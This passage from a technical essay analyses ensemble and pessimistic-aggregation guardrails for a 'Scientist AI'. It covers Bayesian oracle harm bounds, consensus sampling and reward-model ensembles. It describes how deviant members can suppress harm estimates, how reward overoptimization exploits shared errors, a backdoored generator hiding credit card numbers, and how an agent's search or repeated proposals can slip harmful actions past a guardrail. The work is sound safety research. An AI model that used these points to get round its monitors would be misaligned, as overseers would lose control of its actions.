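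A theory can agree with all past data and then deviate even if it contains no agents. Hutter considers a predictor with a universal prior that has seen the sun rise n times. It assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to a failure on the next day, where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. The number 2²⁰ has a short program, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to a failure after 2²⁰ sunrises than after a random number of similar size. Earlier sunrises can't rule out a theory that predicts a failure on that day, because the theory predicted all of them correctly.

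Christiano's scenario is remote, because no network that engineers could train today would simulate a universe to find a better prediction. But the Scientist AI's prior also falls exponentially with a theory's length, and averaging over weights couldn't solve the problem if it arose. If the target posterior gave a malign theory substantial weight, every accurate member of an ensemble would reproduce that theory's influence.

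### Deferring when the leading models disagree

An operator can let weights follow accuracy without letting the leading member decide alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such a method for a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. The system keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and does the following at each step:

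1. Rank the models by posterior weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, take the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Choose an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

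Suppose a deviant model has 99.5% of the weight and predicts with certainty that the demonstrator will heat the tank. An accurate model has the remaining 0.5% and gives this a probability of 0.02. A linear pool would heat the tank more than 99% of the time. With α = 0.001, Cohen's method keeps both models, heats the tank on its own with a probability of 0.02, and asks the demonstrator with a probability of 0.98. As long as the system keeps the true model, it never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. A deviant model can still make the system ask the demonstrator unnecessary questions.

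Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays in this set with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The reciprocal of its posterior weight starts at 1/w and doesn't rise on average when the observations follow the true model, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁵, the true model always stays in the set with a probability of at least 99.9%.

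The other guarantees are much looser. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help has a finite expected value, so the system asks less and less often. In a toy example with about half a million models and 17 possible actions, the system learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. It asked for help in an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. With equal priors on the models, the proven limit on the sum of cubed probabilities in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

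Their final theorem shows that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. But the theorem's upper limit on the imitator's risk falls only with roughly the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator. With two actions, 1,000 steps and the values of w and α above, that probability would have to be about 10^(−340,000,000) before the theorem limited the imitator's risk to 1%. The theorem shows that this kind of caution works in principle, but it gives no useful limit for a real plant.

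The proofs also assume that one of the models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. An operator has to set α well below the true model's prior weight, and they can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight. The final theorem also assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. An ensemble of inference networks may have no member that matches the target posterior, and it has no demonstrator who knows the right answer. The operator could instead run more simulations or withhold the prediction.

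### Abstaining with fixed weights

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that does not need any member to be exactly right. The method applies to models that generate answers, such as text or images, and requires only that some number s of the k models be safe, even if no one knows which. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

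In each round, the chance of producing a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the average probability that the s safest models assign to it, so over R rounds the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of those models. Suppose two models each have a 10⁻⁹ chance of giving an unsafe answer and a third always gives one. A plain mixture of the three gives an unsafe answer a third of the time, but with s = 2 and R = 4, this method's risk is at most 4 × 10⁻⁹.

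Kalai and colleagues tested this with copies of an image generator, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture it made. Across 30 prompts, their method never returned a picture with a hidden number. With R = 1 it returned nothing for 37% of the prompts, and with R = 4 it always returned a picture. They describe the experiment as a sanity check, because the unsafe copy gave zero probability to every picture except its own.

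The method depends on safe models giving similar probabilities to the same answers. Separately trained language models may rarely give similar probabilities to long texts, and the method would then almost always abstain. Yes-or-no answers and short factual ones are more promising. In a Scientist AI, the method might suit the Explainer, which generates statements for the Predictor to evaluate.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording how often it accepts answers and excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task. This brings back some of the weakness of learned weights, since a deviant model that has agreed with the others so far would stay in the group.

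### The price of limiting influence

With fixed weights, a linear pool's log loss can exceed member m's by up to ln(1/w_m) on every prediction, which is the earlier limit of log M when all M weights are equal. If Bayes' rule updates the weights, the regret bound limits the total excess over all predictions to the same quantity, where w_m is the starting weight. For ten members with equal starting weights, this quantity is 2.3 nats, so over 1,000 predictions the excess could reach 2,300 nats with fixed weights but only 2.3 nats with learned ones. Learned weights keep the total this low by letting one member dominate the pool.

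Capping each member's learned weight at 0.5 ensures that a deviant member can at most halve the others' estimate, but the pool's loss can then exceed that of a member at the cap by up to 0.69 nats per prediction. An operator can also lower the limit for action so that the plant's 5% rule stays reliable when one member might deviate. The operator would then block any action whose pooled risk is above 4.5% with ten equal members, or above 2.5% with a cap of 0.5. With a member whose weight is 99.5%, the limit would have to be about 0.02%, which would block almost everything.

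Learned weights help most when members differ greatly in accuracy. Inference networks trained by the same recipe usually don't, and an operator can use simulated tests to remove poor ones before deployment. For such an ensemble, a linear pool with fixed weights loses little accuracy compared with learned weights. It also limits how far one member can lower the combined probability of a risk below the average of the other members, to a fraction equal to that member's weight.

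## Using the worst case across members to estimate harm

A linear pool limits an honest member's influence as much as a deviant one's. If one member of ten outputs 0.40 for the probability of a runaway reaction and the others output 0, the average is 0.04, and the operator heats the tank. *Pessimistic aggregation* gives more weight to higher estimates of harm, so that a few of them can block an action.

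### Four pessimistic rules

- The *maximum* is the highest of the members' estimates.
- A *high quantile* ignores a fixed share of the highest estimates. With ten members, the operator could use the second-highest.
- *Mean plus spread* adds k times the members' standard deviation to their mean.
- The *tail average* is the mean of the highest few estimates, such as the top two.

The table applies these rules, and the plain mean, to three sets of ten outputs.

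| Rule | One outputs 0.30, nine 0.02 | Three output 0.30, seven 0.02 | Nine output 0.30, one 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.27 |
| Second-highest | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean plus spread (k = 1) | 0.132 | 0.232 | 0.36 |
| Average of the top two | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Taking the maximum lets one honest member flag a harm even if the other nine share a goal of hiding it, but it also lets one faulty member block everything. The outputs in the first column could come from either situation, and no rule based only on the outputs can distinguish the two.

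The other rules are compromises. Using the second-highest estimate alerts the operator to a danger only if at least two members detect it. Mean plus spread becomes stricter as k grows, and at k = √(M − 1), which is 3 for ten members, it is never below the maximum. Oddly, a deviant member that outputs 0 raises this rule's combined estimate by increasing the spread, as the last column shows.

As with the linear pool, a faulty member that gives a very high risk both for releasing an answer and for withholding it can hide a danger from a guardrail that compares the two. The operator should therefore compute each member's own rise in log-odds and take the highest. Comparing risks within each member also helps when waiting is dangerous. If the members' estimates range from 1% to 10% for the risk of an emergency shutdown and from 20% to 40% for the risk of doing nothing, a rule that blocks any action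 with a maximum above 5% would block the shutdown, even though every member gives it a lower risk than doing nothing.

### The cost in false alarms

Suppose each member wrongly flags a safe action 2% of the time, independently of the others. With ten members, the chance that none of them flags a given safe action is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so using the maximum wrongly flags about 18% of safe actions.

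| Members | False alarms, maximum | False alarms, second-highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 26.4% |

The ensemble raises fewer false alarms when its members make the same mistakes. If all ten members raised false alarms on the same actions, the false-alarm rate would stay at 2%, but the ensemble would then be no better than a single network.

The maximum also tends to rise as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of fifty is 2.25 above. An operator who adds members without raising the harm limit therefore gets a stricter guardrail, even though the actions are no more dangerous.

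Using the second-highest estimate instead of the maximum reduces false alarms and misses few additional dangers. Suppose each of ten members independently misses a real danger 10% of the time. All ten miss it with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and fewer than two flag it with probability about 9 × 10⁻⁹. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every member miss it, both rules fail about 1% of the time. The maximum is clearly better only if the operator expects most members to be deviant and only one to be honest.

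### Pessimism over theories and pessimism over networks

An operator can take the worst case over theories, networks or both. Suppose the first of two networks has found both theories about the chemical plant, but the second never found theory A, under which a runaway is likely.

| | Average over theories | Maximum over theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First network | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Second network | 0.02 | 0.02 |
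| Average of the networks | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Maximum of the networks | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Pessimism over theories responds to uncertainty about the world, and it would change the answer even if the operator could compute the target posterior exactly. It does not correct the second network's failure, because that network has no bad theory to be pessimistic about. Pessimism over networks does correct it, but on its own it only recovers the first network's 0.50, which is the target.

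### The Bayesian oracle bounds

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; published at UAI 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study pessimism over theories, which they compare to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm lets the majority outvote that person. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right one, but using it gives an absurd theory as much weight as a plausible one. The paper therefore looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

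The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the true theory has a positive prior. Let h(T) be the probability of harm under theory T, and let C be the theory with the highest product P(T | D) h(T). After enough data, the true theory T* has the highest posterior of all. From then on,

P(T* | D) h(C) ≥ P(C | D) h(C) ≥ P(T* | D) h(T*).

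The first step holds because no theory has a higher posterior than T*, and the second because C has the highest product. Dividing by P(T* | D) gives h(C) ≥ h(T*), so the cautious theory's estimate is at least the true risk. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

The second bound allows for observations that are not independent, as is usual for an agent, whose observations depend on its earlier actions. It takes the highest h(T) among the leading theories, which are chosen with the same cut-off α as in the imitator by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. A smaller α keeps more theories. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this maximum is at least as high as the true risk at all times and for all actions. For example, if that prior is 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

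In the plant example, the rules become less strict as evidence comes in. Each laboratory test without a runaway divides the odds of theory A by 49.

| Tests without a runaway | Posterior of A | Average | Highest product | Maximum, α = 0.01 | Maximum, α = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 (tie) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
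| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

After one test the average already permits heating under the plant's 5% rule. The pessimistic rules require one or two more tests. (In the second row the two theories' products are both exactly 0.0196, and the paper's guardrail rejects an action if any of the tied theories predicts too much harm.)

Keeping improbable theories also helps against tampering with records. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the recording works, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt at tampering.

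### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no weights determines its average reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all theories have equal priors. The agent prefers high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the episode. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and the team ran 10,000 of them for each setting.

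With a low limit on the permitted risk, a guardrail that used the plain average over theories had no deaths at all. With a higher limit the agent died often. The results of the second pessimistic rule depended heavily on α:

- With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward.
- With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent.
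- In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths.

The rule based on the highest product was about as conservative as the second rule with a low α. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it permitted a 10% risk at each step, because that risk over 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The guarantee is vacuous for most of these settings. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing for an α above about 0.001. With a large α, the estimates were still at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave estimates that were too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, for which avoiding underestimates matters less.

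### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The bandit's agent seeks reward, and a separate guardrail restrains it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead build the pessimism into the agent. The agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It lets a human mentor choose the next action if that plan's worst-case value is zero, or if the mentor would do considerably better according to a randomly drawn model of the world and the mentor.

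Over time the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For each such event E, consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so data cannot lower the posterior of the second relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time is at most

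(1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the prior of the true world and c is the prior of the second model divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Nobody needs to describe E in advance, which is the theorem's main attraction.

Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for realistic sets of models. Their proof also doesn't apply to an ensemble of networks, because it needs the set of models to include one that predicts disaster for each event up to some level of complexity. Ten networks trained to match one posterior don't include such models. Adding them on purpose would make the maximum harm estimate block every new action, which Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids because it has a mentor.

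### When one network supplies the posterior

The exploding bandit has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can calculate the posterior over them exactly. A Scientist AI would have to rely on a network's approximation, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of errors in that approximation as an open problem.

Lowering α can compensate for moderate errors in the posterior. Suppose the network's estimate of each theory's posterior is off by at most a factor of r. The true theory's estimated posterior is then at least 1/r of its real value, so dividing the limit on α by r restores the guarantee. With r = 100, the earlier limit falls from 0.0005 to 0.000005, which lets in more far-fetched theories and blocks more actions. But if the network never found the true theory, r is infinite and no α restores the guarantee. The network could also have found theory A but wrongly output 0.02 as the probability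 of the runaway that A predicts. Then the maximum over theories is 0.02, however many theories the set contains.

Also taking the maximum over several networks would fix both failures if at least one network got both the theory and its prediction right. The theorem relies on the same kind of assumption about theories.

An online note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, challenges that assumption. It argues that the bound is worthless unless the true theory is among those considered, and that checking this for a system used across open-ended domains means checking that its world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its ban on text written with language models, so it carries no authority, but its argument can be judged on its merits.

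The main objection is right, and the paper gives an example of the problem. If a coin is fair but the only two theories give heads 60% and 40%, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other. The paper offers a partial fallback for independent data, since the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. However, a theory can be close to the truth on average and still be wrong about rare harms. The authors hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations of the data, which could remove the need for one theory that gets everything right.

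The note also objects that the proofs allow only countably many theories. That matters less here, because theories written as finite texts are countable.

### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers have tested pessimism over networks mostly on *reward models*, networks that learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's responses. Developers then adjust the chatbot to get high scores. Too much adjustment causes *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Higher scores are meant to indicate better responses, so the pessimistic rule is to use the lowest score that any member gives.

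In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels from the same pretrained base, varying only the seed, and compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

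One test generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three rules beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not. In the other test, which trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

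Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with real preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their seed and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

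The table shows how often a larger reward model rated the selected summary above one from the unoptimized model, for the largest reward models and the mean rule.

| Reward model | Preferred summaries |
| --- | --- |
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuned from one pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five pretrained separately | 90% |

Differences between rules were small, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. More worryingly, some flaws survived in every ensemble. The minimum cannot help when every member rewards the same flaw. Reinforcement learning against an ensemble doubled the length of summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, all the chatbots learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. List-format answers rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

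The two studies also differ in how they could detect failure. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when the judge was a separate language model than when it had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. A test of inference networks could likewise miss failures if the network that checks the ensemble was trained the same way as the ensemble.

Later work has tried to reduce the memory and computation that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that ensembles need too much of both, even with low-rank adapters, and seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with one reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several lighter designs. In one comparison it cites, ensembles of adapters resisted overoptimization better than ensembles whose members share everything except the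 last layer. Another approach averages the reward models' weights into one network, which is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs but leaves no separate members to take a worst case across. None of these designs pretrains the members separately, which was the change that helped most in the 2023 experiments.

### Why optimization finds the errors that members share

The same problem arises if an agent searches for actions that its guardrail will pass. Suppose each of five networks independently misjudges one harmful action in 1,000 as safe, and all five misjudge one in a million for a shared reason. Under the maximum rule, a harmful action passes only if all five misjudge it. The table gives the chance that at least one of the agent's harmful candidates passes.

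| Candidates tried | One network, its own errors | Five networks, independent errors | Five networks, shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001% |
| 12,500 | over 99.9% | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10⁻⁹ | 63% |

The ensemble removes almost all independent errors, so nearly every harmful action that still passes does so because the members share an error. These shared errors are too rare to show up in a random test, but a long enough search finds them. Reinforcement learning needs fewer attempts than random search because it repeats whatever scored well before.

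Eisenstein and colleagues add that members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data, which is where optimization pushes outputs. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness.

An operator can make the search harder by keeping the guardrail's estimates out of the agent's training and by limiting how many candidates the agent may propose. The simulator can also supply new training cases near any action the agent settles on.

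### Confidence intervals and abstention

The Scientist AI proposal of 2025 involves confidence intervals. If an ensemble produces them, the upper end of each interval is the mean of the members' estimates plus a multiple of their spread, so using the upper end is one of the pessimistic rules above. The proposal then has the same weakness as the reward-model ensembles, because members that share an error produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

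*Conformal prediction* uses simulated cases to set the limit and doesn't need an ensemble. The operator simulates 999 cases that end in harm, records the network's estimate for each, and blocks any action whose estimate is at or above the tenth-lowest. A new harmful case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls below the limit with a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The same procedure works if the score is the maximum or the mean of an ensemble. The operator can therefore compare the rules fairly by setting each one's limit to miss 1% of harmful cases and choosing the rule with the fewest false alarms.

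Before blocking an action, the proposed system can also use more computation on a doubtful query, generating explanations until the estimate becomes more certain. It abstains only if this fails. The extra computation can reduce computational uncertainty, whereas taking the maximum over a fixed set of networks only makes the estimate more cautious.

An agent can propose another action after one is refused. If 1% of harmful actions pass, an agent that proposes 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Shutting the agent down at the third refusal lowers this to about 3%. An agent that has learned which actions pass would do better than random. The 1% would then no longer apply, because the agent's proposals would not come from the same distribution as the simulated cases.
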